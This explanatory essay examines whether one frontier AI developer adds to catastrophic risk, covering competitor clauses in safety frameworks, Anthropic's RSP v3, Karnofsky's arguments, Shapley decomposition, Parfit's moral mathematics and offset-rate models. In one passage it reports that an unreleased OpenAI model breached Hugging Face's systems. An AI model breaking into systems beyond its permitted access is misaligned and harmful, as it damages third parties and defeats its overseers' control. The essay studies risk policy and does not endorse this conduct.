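# How much one frontier AI developer adds to catastrophic risk, compared with a world without it

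## The claim that another developer would build it anyway

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some of these companies warn that such models could one day cause a catastrophe, but build them anyway. A common justification is that if one developer stopped, another would build the same systems and might take less care. The claim that total risk would therefore be no lower without a given developer is called the replaceability claim.

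Catastrophic risk means the probability of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the breakdown of global systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much lower threshold, "severe harm", which starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer could therefore add a good deal to the risk of severe harm as OpenAI defines it while adding very little to the risks Anthropic's policy covers.

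Measuring how much risk a developer adds means comparing the actual world with a specified alternative, which philosophers and economists call a counterfactual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent now and would be 9 percent if one company stopped training new models for a year. Its decision to continue then adds one percentage point. Nobody can observe the 9 percent, so people have to argue for it. The answer also depends on which alternative they choose. When a developer's defenders talk about the world "without us", they could mean a world where the company pauses for a year, closes for good or never existed. The developer might increase risk compared with one of these alternatives and reduce it compared with another.

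### Competitor clauses, 2023 to 2026

The replaceability claim entered company safety policies as grounds for an emergency exception. In September 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that each developer write down what level of capability it could handle safely and when it would be too dangerous to go on. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also addressed the worry that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead. It proposed a clause that would let a developer keep scaling, meaning keep training more capable models, if the developer believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation.

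METR set demanding conditions for using this clause. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that bound every developer, itself included. A company using the clause could not claim that its systems were safe, only that stopping alone would make things no better.

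Anthropic's first RSP, published the same month, allowed a narrower exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the footnote, which said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, published thirteen months later in October 2024, required much less. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

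OpenAI added its own clause to its framework in April 2025. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one opens an unprecedented route. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system at either level without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards for that capability. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. The wording is stricter than that, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only under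 these conditions and may not drop them.

OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than METR's because it depends on what a rival has already done, not on a forecast. But unlike METR's version, it wouldn't require OpenAI to admit that its models were unsafe, only to say that it was changing its safeguards. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, they could all gradually lower their safeguards until they were just above those of the least careful company, though no further.

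OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The rewrite comes after one unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another, Astra, showed signs of Critical ability in cyberattack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together its new monitoring, alignment and security measures, but did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it was still judging Astra by the existing framework.

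### Anthropic's collective-action argument

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic turned the exception into the starting point. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The reasoning, which Anthropic kept in its July 2026 text, runs as follows:

1. The world's total catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do.
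2. That total is what matters to society, and not whether one company's models meet a fixed standard.
3. If one developer pauses to install safety measures while others go ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
4. The developer that paused, meanwhile, loses its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit.
5. The result could be a less safe world, so a developer should not bind itself to measures that make sense only if others take them too.

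The first two steps are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is ambiguous because "pace" might mean speed or the standard of care. If the leading company paused, the frontier might move more slowly while the others caught up, and Anthropic's passage assigns no value to the time gained. A pause by a company well behind would change the frontier's speed very little. The fourth step holds only if a developer must keep building its own frontier models to do useful safety research, which is an empirical question. Anthropic says "could", and adds that the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

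Anthropic did not rule out stopping, either. It retained two conditional promises about models powerful enough, roughly, to replace its whole research staff or double the rate of AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too. The claim that another developer would build it anyway fails in the first case and is weaker in the second, because the competitors are careful. The promises don't cover the most likely case, in which several competitors are close and some are careless, so Anthropic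 would decide for itself whether to delay.

### Karnofsky's case against pausing alone

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original proposal, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In his long personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the plan never included getting responsible companies to slow down unilaterally, and cites METR's escape clause as evidence. He now thinks the clause's dire wording was a mistake, because it assumed there would be a moment when a company could announce immediate danger and be believed.

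He instead expects a "grey zone", a long period in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet persuade others that it is high. He gives Anthropic as an example. In May 2025 it switched on stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped at that point would look deluded and over-alarmist.

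The old policy was also distorting work inside Anthropic. Its next levels seemed to require defences against state-backed thieves sooner than Karnofsky believes any company could build them without pausing, potentially for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds. He does not think they judged unreasonably, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This would be some reason to distrust rigid promises even if Anthropic had no careless rivals.

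Karnofsky's argument about rivals goes further than Anthropic's official text. He doubts that competition between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer that all of them held back, but each gains by pressing on, and agreements can solve the problem. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that it would motivate them and probably help them raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose that everyone stop, so a company that falls behind by pausing may also lose influence over whether others do.

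If that is right, a lone pause speeds up the companies it was meant to warn. That is a stronger claim than "others would build it anyway" and needs its own evidence. Karnofsky declines to name the companies and offers no data about them. He is well placed to judge, but he also works for a company that benefits if his judgment is correct.

Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like these. Six months later, events at OpenAI partly tested that prediction. After the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The halt was short, and it was prompted partly by an embarrassing security failure rather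 than by a written threshold, so it hardly refutes Karnofsky. But it does show that a leading developer can decide that some delay is worthwhile. For longer delays, OpenAI now also looks to joint action. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published amid the calls for a slower pace that began in September 2026, combines collective action among developers with government intervention.

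Karnofsky can imagine future circumstances in which a developer should pause alone, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time, but he has very little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance. He also says he would not want Anthropic to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

### The withdrawn commitment

Many people had understood the earlier policy as a promise. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* described a hopeful future in which developers commit to stop scaling at certain capability levels and resume only after meeting safety targets. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Karnofsky had already argued in the post that Anthropic could always revise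 the policy, though he conceded that the company was responsible for giving a firmer impression.

The complaint can be fair even if the collective-action argument is sound. A company may have good reasons for dropping a promise it should not have made, and outsiders may still have less reason to believe its next one. Williams and Freund end up close to this position. They were alarmed at first but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep, and they had never thought a pause likely. They point out, though, that Anthropic used to start from a high standard it could lower if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from a lower one and will adopt stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

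Anthropic's change to its framework matters for the claim that another developer would build it anyway, because developers watch one another. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Each company that announces it cannot hold back alone gives the next a better reason to say the same, so making the claim can help make it true. Williams and Freund also argue that if, by Anthropic's own reasoning, only rules that bind everyone can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for such rules than it appears to be.

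### Three claims that sound alike

Developers and their defenders switch between three claims. The first is that risk would be unchanged without them, which is the plain replaceability claim. The second is that risk would be higher without them, which is what Anthropic's passage suggests about a pause. The third is that their own systems add little risk, which underlies OpenAI's condition that lower safeguards must not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic calls this third kind of argument marginal risk analysis and has rules for disclosing when it relies on it. The argument is that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A person can accept any one of these claims without knowing several things that determine how much risk the developer adds.

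| Claim | Timing | Relative safety | Rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk would be unchanged without us" | Would others reach the same capability as soon, or a year later? | Would they be equally careful, or does a difference in care happen to cancel a delay? | Would they keep their present speed and safeguards? |
| "Risk would be higher without us" | How much time would the world gain, and what is that time worth? | Who would take the developer's place, and how much less careful are they? | Does the developer's presence make rivals more careful, or make them hurry? |
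| "Our own systems add little" | Did the developer bring forward the date at which rivals' systems appeared? | Would those systems be safer or more dangerous if the developer had never existed? | Did competition from the developer help to produce the risks now described as unavoidable? |

The claim that "our own systems add little" is the easiest of the three to support and the least informative about the developer's overall effect on risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivals' models put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and one developer's models raise it to 10.2 percent. Its systems add 0.2 percentage points. But if the rivals got so far only because this developer's results drew money and talent into the race, and the total without it would have been 7 percent, then the developer accounts for 3.2 points. If instead a more reckless company would have taken over its staff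 and customers and brought the total to 12 percent, then the developer has lowered risk by 1.8 points, even though its models are the same in both cases.

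## Dividing one developer's effect on risk into three parts

A developer's effect on risk is the probability of catastrophe in the actual world minus the probability in the chosen alternative. Both probabilities must cover the same long period. If the period ended in 2030, a developer that brought a catastrophe forward from 2031 to 2029 would seem to have caused it, and one that delayed it from 2029 to 2031 would seem to have prevented it.

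### Four different alternatives

A fourth, milder scenario is that the company skips a single release, rather than never existing, closing for good or pausing for a year. Each of the four scenarios changes different things.

A world where the company was never founded lacks everything it has done: its models, its published research, the investors it attracted and the example it set. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so in that world OpenAI might be a different company too. Imagining an earlier change means inventing more history. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* changes history much further back, imagining a world where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who later led DeepMind and OpenAI. People sometimes blame Yudkowsky and his allies for starting the race to build powerful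 AI. The essay argues that these critics tend to assume AI companies would have cared about safety even without Yudkowsky's influence.

Shutting the company down today would not undo the speed-up it has already caused. Rivals would keep what they learned from it and investors would stay interested, but its engineers, chips and customers would go elsewhere. A person can therefore consistently regret that Anthropic was founded and want it to continue, because founding it could have raised risk and closing it now could raise risk further by removing whatever extra care the company takes.

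During a one-year pause, the company survives and can put its staff to work on safety. Rivals gain only the customers who won't wait and the engineers who leave. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes a three-month pause in which Anthropic would move all its resources to safety research, let outsiders verify that it had done so, and ask the other companies to join. The essay argues that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too", and that the less willing companies could not catch up much in three months. One commenter replied that a company can pause alone only once, and that the pause would be very unlikely to spread. Anthropic's own view is that a meaningful pause would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in *Why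 Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

Skipping a release changes the least. The company keeps training and can still use the model internally, while customers use a competitor's model for a few months. If rivals have similar models, this hardly affects when dangerous capabilities arrive, though it can affect what other people do. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. The essay on pausing attributes that call more to the decision to withhold the model than to the model's hacking abilities, but this is a guess, since the two came together.

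### Three effects that do not overlap

The world with the developer and the chosen alternative without it can differ in three ways: when dangerous capabilities arrive, how careful the company in the developer's position is, and how everyone else behaves.

The acceleration effect is the change in risk from capabilities arriving sooner. The safety margin is the change in risk from the developer being safer, or less safe, than its replacement, which is whichever developer or mix of developers would take over its users, staff, computing power and position if it left. Both hold rivals' behaviour fixed. Rivals' response is the change in risk from the developer's effect on other developers' resources, speed or caution.

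Holding rivals' behaviour fixed means that they keep their own plans, budgets and precautions but add whatever they inherit when a developer leaves, since rivals are usually the replacement. So an engineer who would move from Anthropic to OpenAI is part of the replacement, and what that engineer would do at OpenAI affects the acceleration effect and the safety margin. If an investor would never have put money into AI without Anthropic's results, that money counts under rivals' response instead.

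A single piece of work can count under two headings. Suppose a developer invents a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models. The reduction in risk from its own models is part of its safety margin. If Google adopts the method, the reduction in risk from Google's models is part of rivals' response. If the developer's lobbying produces a law that makes its competitors more careful, that benefit also counts as rivals' response, even though a government made the law.

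It is easy to count the same speedup twice. A critic might estimate that a developer brought dangerous capabilities forward by six months, then add a separate harm for making its rivals race. But the six months may already include time gained because the rivals raced. That time should be counted only in rivals' response, so that the acceleration effect covers just the time gained through the developer's own work.

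### An invented example

Suppose the developer's closing today would leave a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. None of the numbers here is an estimate of anything. Each effect multiplies the risk:

risk with the developer = risk without it × acceleration × safety margin × rivals' response

Say that earlier arrival multiplies risk by 1.10, because it leaves less time for safety research. The developer is more careful than its replacement, so the safety margin multiplies risk by 0.85. Its presence makes rivals hurry, which multiplies risk by 1.08. Then

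20% × 1.10 × 0.85 × 1.08 = 20.2%

In that order, risk rises 2.0 percentage points from 20 percent to 22, falls 3.3 points to 18.7, and rises 1.5 points to 20.2. What the developer does matters a lot, even though it adds only 0.2 points overall. If it could keep its safety margin without making its rivals hurry, risk would be 18.7 percent, lower than if it closed.

The total is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. A safety multiplier of 0.84 instead of 0.85 would turn a small increase in risk into a tiny decrease, which is why the dispute over Anthropic depends so heavily on where the break-even point lies.

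The size of each step depends on the order of multiplication. If the safety margin comes first, it takes 15 percent off 20 rather than off 22, so it is worth −3.0 points instead of −3.3. Earlier arrival then adds 10 percent to 17 rather than to 20, or +1.7 instead of +2.0. Nothing about the world has changed, and the total is the same. Three effects can come in six orders:

| Order of multiplication | Acceleration | Safety margin | Rivals' response | Total |
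|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, safety, rivals | +2.0 | −3.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Safety, acceleration, rivals | +1.7 | −3.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Acceleration, rivals, safety | +2.0 | −3.6 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Rivals, acceleration, safety | +2.2 | −3.6 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Safety, rivals, acceleration | +1.8 | −3.0 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Rivals, safety, acceleration | +1.8 | −3.2 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Average of all six | +1.9 | −3.3 | +1.6 | +0.2 |

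A defender of the developer can make the safety margin look larger by calculating it last, after the other effects have raised the risk that it reduces. This increases the margin from 3.0 points to 3.6, even though the evidence is the same.

Forecasters have the same problem when they try to explain the difference between an old forecast and a new one by changing the inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that the inputs' contributions add up to the whole difference whatever the order of the changes, but that an input's share can vary greatly with the order. A common remedy is to average each input's contribution over all the orders. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

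This average is called the Shapley value. According to *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), it is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the total, and a factor that never makes any difference must get a share of zero. In the example, averaging gives +1.9 points for acceleration, −3.3 for the safety margin and +1.6 for rivals' response.

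If each multiplier is constant, averaging mostly affects presentation. The multipliers are the same in every order, so reporting them as 1.10, 0.85 and 1.08 avoids the problem. But they may not be constant. A very careful developer may do less harm by arriving early than a careless one would, in which case the multiplier for earlier arrival depends on who arrives. To allow for that, an analyst would need a separate risk estimate for each of the eight combinations of the three effects being present or absent, and could then average as before. Multiplication can also give a risk above 100 percent when the starting risk is high, as when 95 percent is multiplied by 1.10. An analyst who starts from such a high figure should multiply the odds instead.

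### What each version of the replaceability claim leaves out

The claim that risk would be unchanged without a developer can mean either that all three effects are zero or that they cancel out. Most people who say "others would build it anyway" seem to mean that all three are zero. If the effects cancel out instead, the total is nearly the same, but the company can still lower risk by improving any one of them.

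In arguing against pausing alone, Anthropic effectively sets the acceleration effect to zero and relies mainly on the safety margin. With the invented numbers, the safety margin alone lowers risk from 20 percent to 17, so a company reasoning this way would conclude that it had lowered risk by three points when it had slightly raised it. Karnofsky also considers rivals' response, but gives it the opposite sign from the example. If a lone pause would spur on companies just behind the frontier, staying in the race holds them back, and the multiplier is below 1.

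Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. "Anthropic sped up AI" is a claim about the acceleration effect and perhaps part of rivals' response. To show that the world is more dangerous with Anthropic in it, the critic must also say who would have been at the frontier instead and how careful they would have been.

| What someone says | Effects they treat as zero | Result with the invented numbers |
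|---|---|---|
| "Others would do exactly the same" | All three | No change |
| "The good we do cancels the harm" | None | +0.2 points |
| "A less careful company would take our place" | Acceleration and rivals' response | −3.0 points |
| "A less careful company would take our place, and our rivals would speed up" | Acceleration | A reduction of more than 3.0 points, with a rivals' multiplier below 1 in place of 1.08 |
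| "This company sped up AI" | Safety margin and rivals' response | +2.0 points |
| "Our own systems add little" | Acceleration and rivals' response | None, because it involves no replacement |

Someone who says "our own systems add little" is usually imagining a world without one particular release. Rivals' systems are the same in that world, so rivals' response is zero. The acceleration effect is also zero if a rival already has the same capability. The only part left is the difference between the developer's safeguards and those of models already on the market.

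GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a sensible measure in general. The first problem is choosing the baseline, the situation a company compares its model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, allows the last of these. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

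*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The gap between the two baselines grows with every release. Each new model may add almost no risk compared with the most dangerous existing model, even as total risk rises year after year. *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post, gives the example of ten companies that each raise risk by 1 percent in a month. Risk rises by 10 percent that month, though each company can say that it added only a little. A company can also make any large increase look small by spreading it over more frequent releases.

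Transport regulators in Europe use a similar rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. The rule works for a new train because people already accept the risk of the old trains, but nobody has decided that the risk from the latest models of a developer's competitors is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised a related worry that if companies count the systems their competitors are expected to build, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

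### When no single developer makes a difference

Even with a fixed baseline and correct arithmetic, the estimate of how much risk one developer adds can be near zero when the developers together are very dangerous. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it. Derek Parfit discussed such cases in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of them, two people shoot and kill a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if either shooter had held fire, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

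Parfit answered in the book that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. To keep bystanders out of the set, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The harm would also have been prevented if the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is excluded because the shooters could have prevented it without him. The test is hard to apply when more people act than are needed to produce the outcome. Parfit imagined five people standing on a platform where the weight of any four would lift a hundred miners to safety, so there is no single smallest group. The same problem could arise with AI if risk would fall sharply once any three of five developers stopped, because nobody could say which three were responsible for its staying high.

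A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* gave a hypothetical example with three AI developers. Each has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of making it safe. The first to build one decides the outcome. The chance that at least one developer builds a superintelligence is 99.2 percent, and the chance that everyone dies is nine tenths of that, or 89.28 percent. With two developers, the chance of everyone dying is 86.4 percent, and with one it is 72 percent. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, although any of the three would create a 72 percent risk if it were the only developer.

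The post had claimed that each of three to ten developers accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. Its author accepted the correction and added that this simple division is more accurate when the risks are small. It is inaccurate when the risks are correlated, as they are if the companies all use similar technology.

One possible fix is to divide the 89.28 points equally, giving each developer 29.76, as the Shapley method does when it treats the three identical developers as the factors. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) argues for this kind of accounting in charity. If Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of good, each can claim all 15, so their claims add up to 30, twice the actual total. Shapley values give them 7.5 each.

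That may be a fair way to share out credit or blame, but it is a poor guide to what one developer should do. Parfit listed reasoning from shares as the first of his five mistakes. In his example, saving a hundred miners takes four rescuers, and four are ready to go. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If the fifth joins, they earn an equal share of the credit, worth twenty lives, but the ten people die. A developer deciding whether to close needs to know what would happen if it did. In the three-developer case, risk would fall by 2.88 points, not 29.76. Averaging over orders in the 20 percent example is harmless by comparison, because it divides one developer's effect among three causes without changing the total.

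Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and argued that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what others are likely to do. He pictured choices as positions on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. In a "flat valley", moving alone makes the outcome neither better nor worse, so anyone who sees the slightest chance that enough others will move should move too. On a "lower peak", moving alone makes the outcome worse, so a person needs to know what the others will do.

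The distinction is a problem for the plain replaceability claim. A developer that says risk would be exactly the same without it is saying that it is in a flat valley. It may have other reasons to continue, such as profit or the good its models do, but catastrophic risk gives it no reason to continue, and even the smallest chance that others would follow it out is a reason to stop. A developer is on a lower peak only if leaving would make things worse. Parfit noticed that a small loss is enough to turn a flat valley into a lower peak, so a developer is on a lower peak if closing would end some useful safety research and achieve nothing else.

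### Whether one departure makes the next easier

Some of Anthropic's critics object that an estimate of what happens when one developer leaves ignores what others might do afterward. In a race among three companies, two must drop out to end it, so once one has left, only one more has to. On this view, the main benefit of removing a developer is that the rest become easier to stop, and a calculation that assumes the other two will keep racing leaves that benefit out.

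In the three-developer case, the first departure lowers the risk by 2.88 points, the second by 14.4 and the third by 72. If one company's leaving created even a 5 percent chance that both of the others would stop as well, that chance would lower the risk by another 4.3 points, more than the direct effect of leaving.

A smaller field may be easier to manage. Two companies can reach an agreement more easily than three. If the competitors are equal, going from three to two also raises each one's chance of winning from a third to a half, so each has more to gain from making the winner's system safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both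 their total speed and the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

But the remaining companies may grow. If two rivals absorb the third's staff, chips and customers, each becomes richer and perhaps harder for a government to restrain, so stopping two large companies may not be easier than stopping three smaller ones. The effect also depends on which company leaves, and a result about the number of firms doesn't account for losing the most careful one.

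The three-part formula counts a change in the chance that other developers stop as part of rivals' response, so the objection does not require a fourth effect. But it does mean that 1.08, or whatever number replaces it, has to cover what rivals and governments might do years after a developer leaves, as well as whether competitors hurry their next release.

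## How much later capabilities arrive if one developer slows or leaves

When a developer stops building models, its rivals do some of the work it would have done. The share they do is the offset rate. If it is 100 percent, the developer's departure delays nothing, so its acceleration effect is zero. If it is lower, dangerous capabilities arrive later. The formula economists use for the offset rate in markets such as oil also works fairly well for the everyday use of AI models, but estimating when somebody will first build a dangerous model requires a different calculation.

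### Withdrawing supply from a market

Imagine that a company leaves a market and takes *w* percent of the supply with it. The shortage raises the price by *p* percent. For each 1 percent rise in price, other producers add *s* percent to supply and buyers cut their purchases by *d* percent. Economists call *s* the elasticity of supply and *d* the elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number. The price settles when the extra output and the forgone purchases together fill the gap:

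s × p + d × p = w, which gives p = w / (s + d)

Only the purchases that buyers give up, d × p, disappear from the market. Dividing them by *w* gives

share that stays withdrawn = d / (d + s)

offset rate = s / (d + s)

With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2, the offset rate is two thirds. If the company had 9 percent of the market before withdrawing, the price rises by 3 percent, other producers replace 6 of the 9 percentage points, and buyers do without the other 3. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

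Energy economists use this ratio to estimate how much world oil consumption falls when one producer stops drilling, or rises when one expands. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2014 that each extra barrel produced because of the Keystone XL pipeline would raise world consumption by only about 0.6 barrels, because other producers would cut back by about 0.4.

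In AI, the formula fits harms that grow with use, such as fraud. If one developer stopped selling its models, most of its customers would switch to a rival, prices might rise, and some use would disappear. Supply would respond slowly at first because rivals need chips to serve more people. But competitors can use a departing developer's chips and hire its engineers, whereas oil that a company leaves underground stays there, so the offset rate is higher in AI than the ordinary elasticities would suggest.

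The formula cannot give a date, though. A dangerous capability exists once any developer builds it, so the delay at the frontier depends on which company gets there first and how far behind the next one is.

### When only the first arrival counts

In a simple model, three developers work independently, and each would take three years on average to reach some capability. Their waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a developer's chance of succeeding in the next month is the same however long it has been trying. Each developer succeeds at a rate of one third per year. Together their rate is one per year, so the first success comes after one year on average. Without one of them, the rate falls to two thirds per year and the average wait rises to 1.5 years, a delay of six months.

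If six developers would each take an average of six years to reach a capability, the first would reach it after one year on average. Removing one developer raises that average to 1.2 years, a delay of 2.4 months.

If *T* is the average wait with everyone in the race and *q* is the chance that the departing developer would have been first, then

delay = T × q / (1 − q)

The delay therefore depends less on the number of companies than on how likely this one was to be first. If a developer with a 50% chance of being first leaves, the wait doubles, however many rivals it has.

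The delay also equals the developer's chance of being first multiplied by its average lead over the runner-up when it is first. In the three-developer case, the chance is one third and the average lead is 1.5 years, which again gives six months. This formula holds for any distribution of arrival times, as long as the rivals carry on as before, which is useful because the exponential distribution describes AI companies poorly. A company that has trained frontier models for five years is closer to the next capability than one that started last week, and the leading companies are usually months apart.

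If the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses for one month, new capabilities arrive one month later. If it pauses for a year, they arrive only three months later, because a rival takes the lead. A pause by a company that would have stayed in second place doesn't delay their first arrival.

### Shared chips and shared ideas

AI developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and read the same research, so their progress is not independent. Suppose the three developers all need a new generation of chips that will take two years to arrive, after which each needs another year on average. Each still takes three years on average, but the first to succeed now does so after an average of two years and four months, or two years and six months if one developer leaves. Losing that developer causes a delay of two months instead of six, because the wait for the chips is the same with or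 without it.

A missing idea has the same effect if a university or another company supplies it, but everyone waits longer if the departing developer would have supplied it. If the remaining two developers need another six months to find the idea themselves, the delay is eight months, which is longer than if the three had never shared anything. All eight months count towards the acceleration effect because they come from losing the developer's own work, not from rivals changing their plans.

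Much past progress was public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient over that period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Those gains would remain if any one developer closed today. But Patel and Han's largest experiments used about one ten-millionth of the computation that a frontier training run can use, and they could not test what companies keep secret.

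### What rivals can take over, and how quickly

Customers can move fastest, since many need only send the same requests to a different company's model. But other companies may not have the capacity to serve them all. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI would gain revenue but would also need chips to serve the new customers. It might have to take some from research, which could slow work on its next model for the first few months.

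Chips take longer to pass to rivals. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which can lease it to someone else, but a rival used to a different type of chip has to adapt its software. If the developer only pauses, it keeps its chips and rivals get none of them. Rivals may not need those chips anyway. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and a company with enough money could outbid other users for the rest. Epoch AI added that the top labs might take a much larger share within a few years. A departing developer's chips would then be harder to replace.

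Engineers can change jobs within weeks, but a team split among four companies may not achieve what it did together. Engineers who leave also take unpublished methods with them. Anthropic seems to think some of its own methods are worth protecting. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that pauses can keep most of its methods to itself, but it loses control of them if it closes. Closing might therefore delay the frontier less than a pause would, at least if the pause lasted long enough for the methods to matter.

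Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without learning how its developer made it. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it requires access to the stronger model, and distillation alone rarely produces a model much better than the original. Some followers therefore progress faster partly because they can copy the leaders. If a leader leaves, these followers lose one model to copy, though other frontier models may work nearly as well.

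### Does the lead come from chips or from methods?

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single training run going above that figure.

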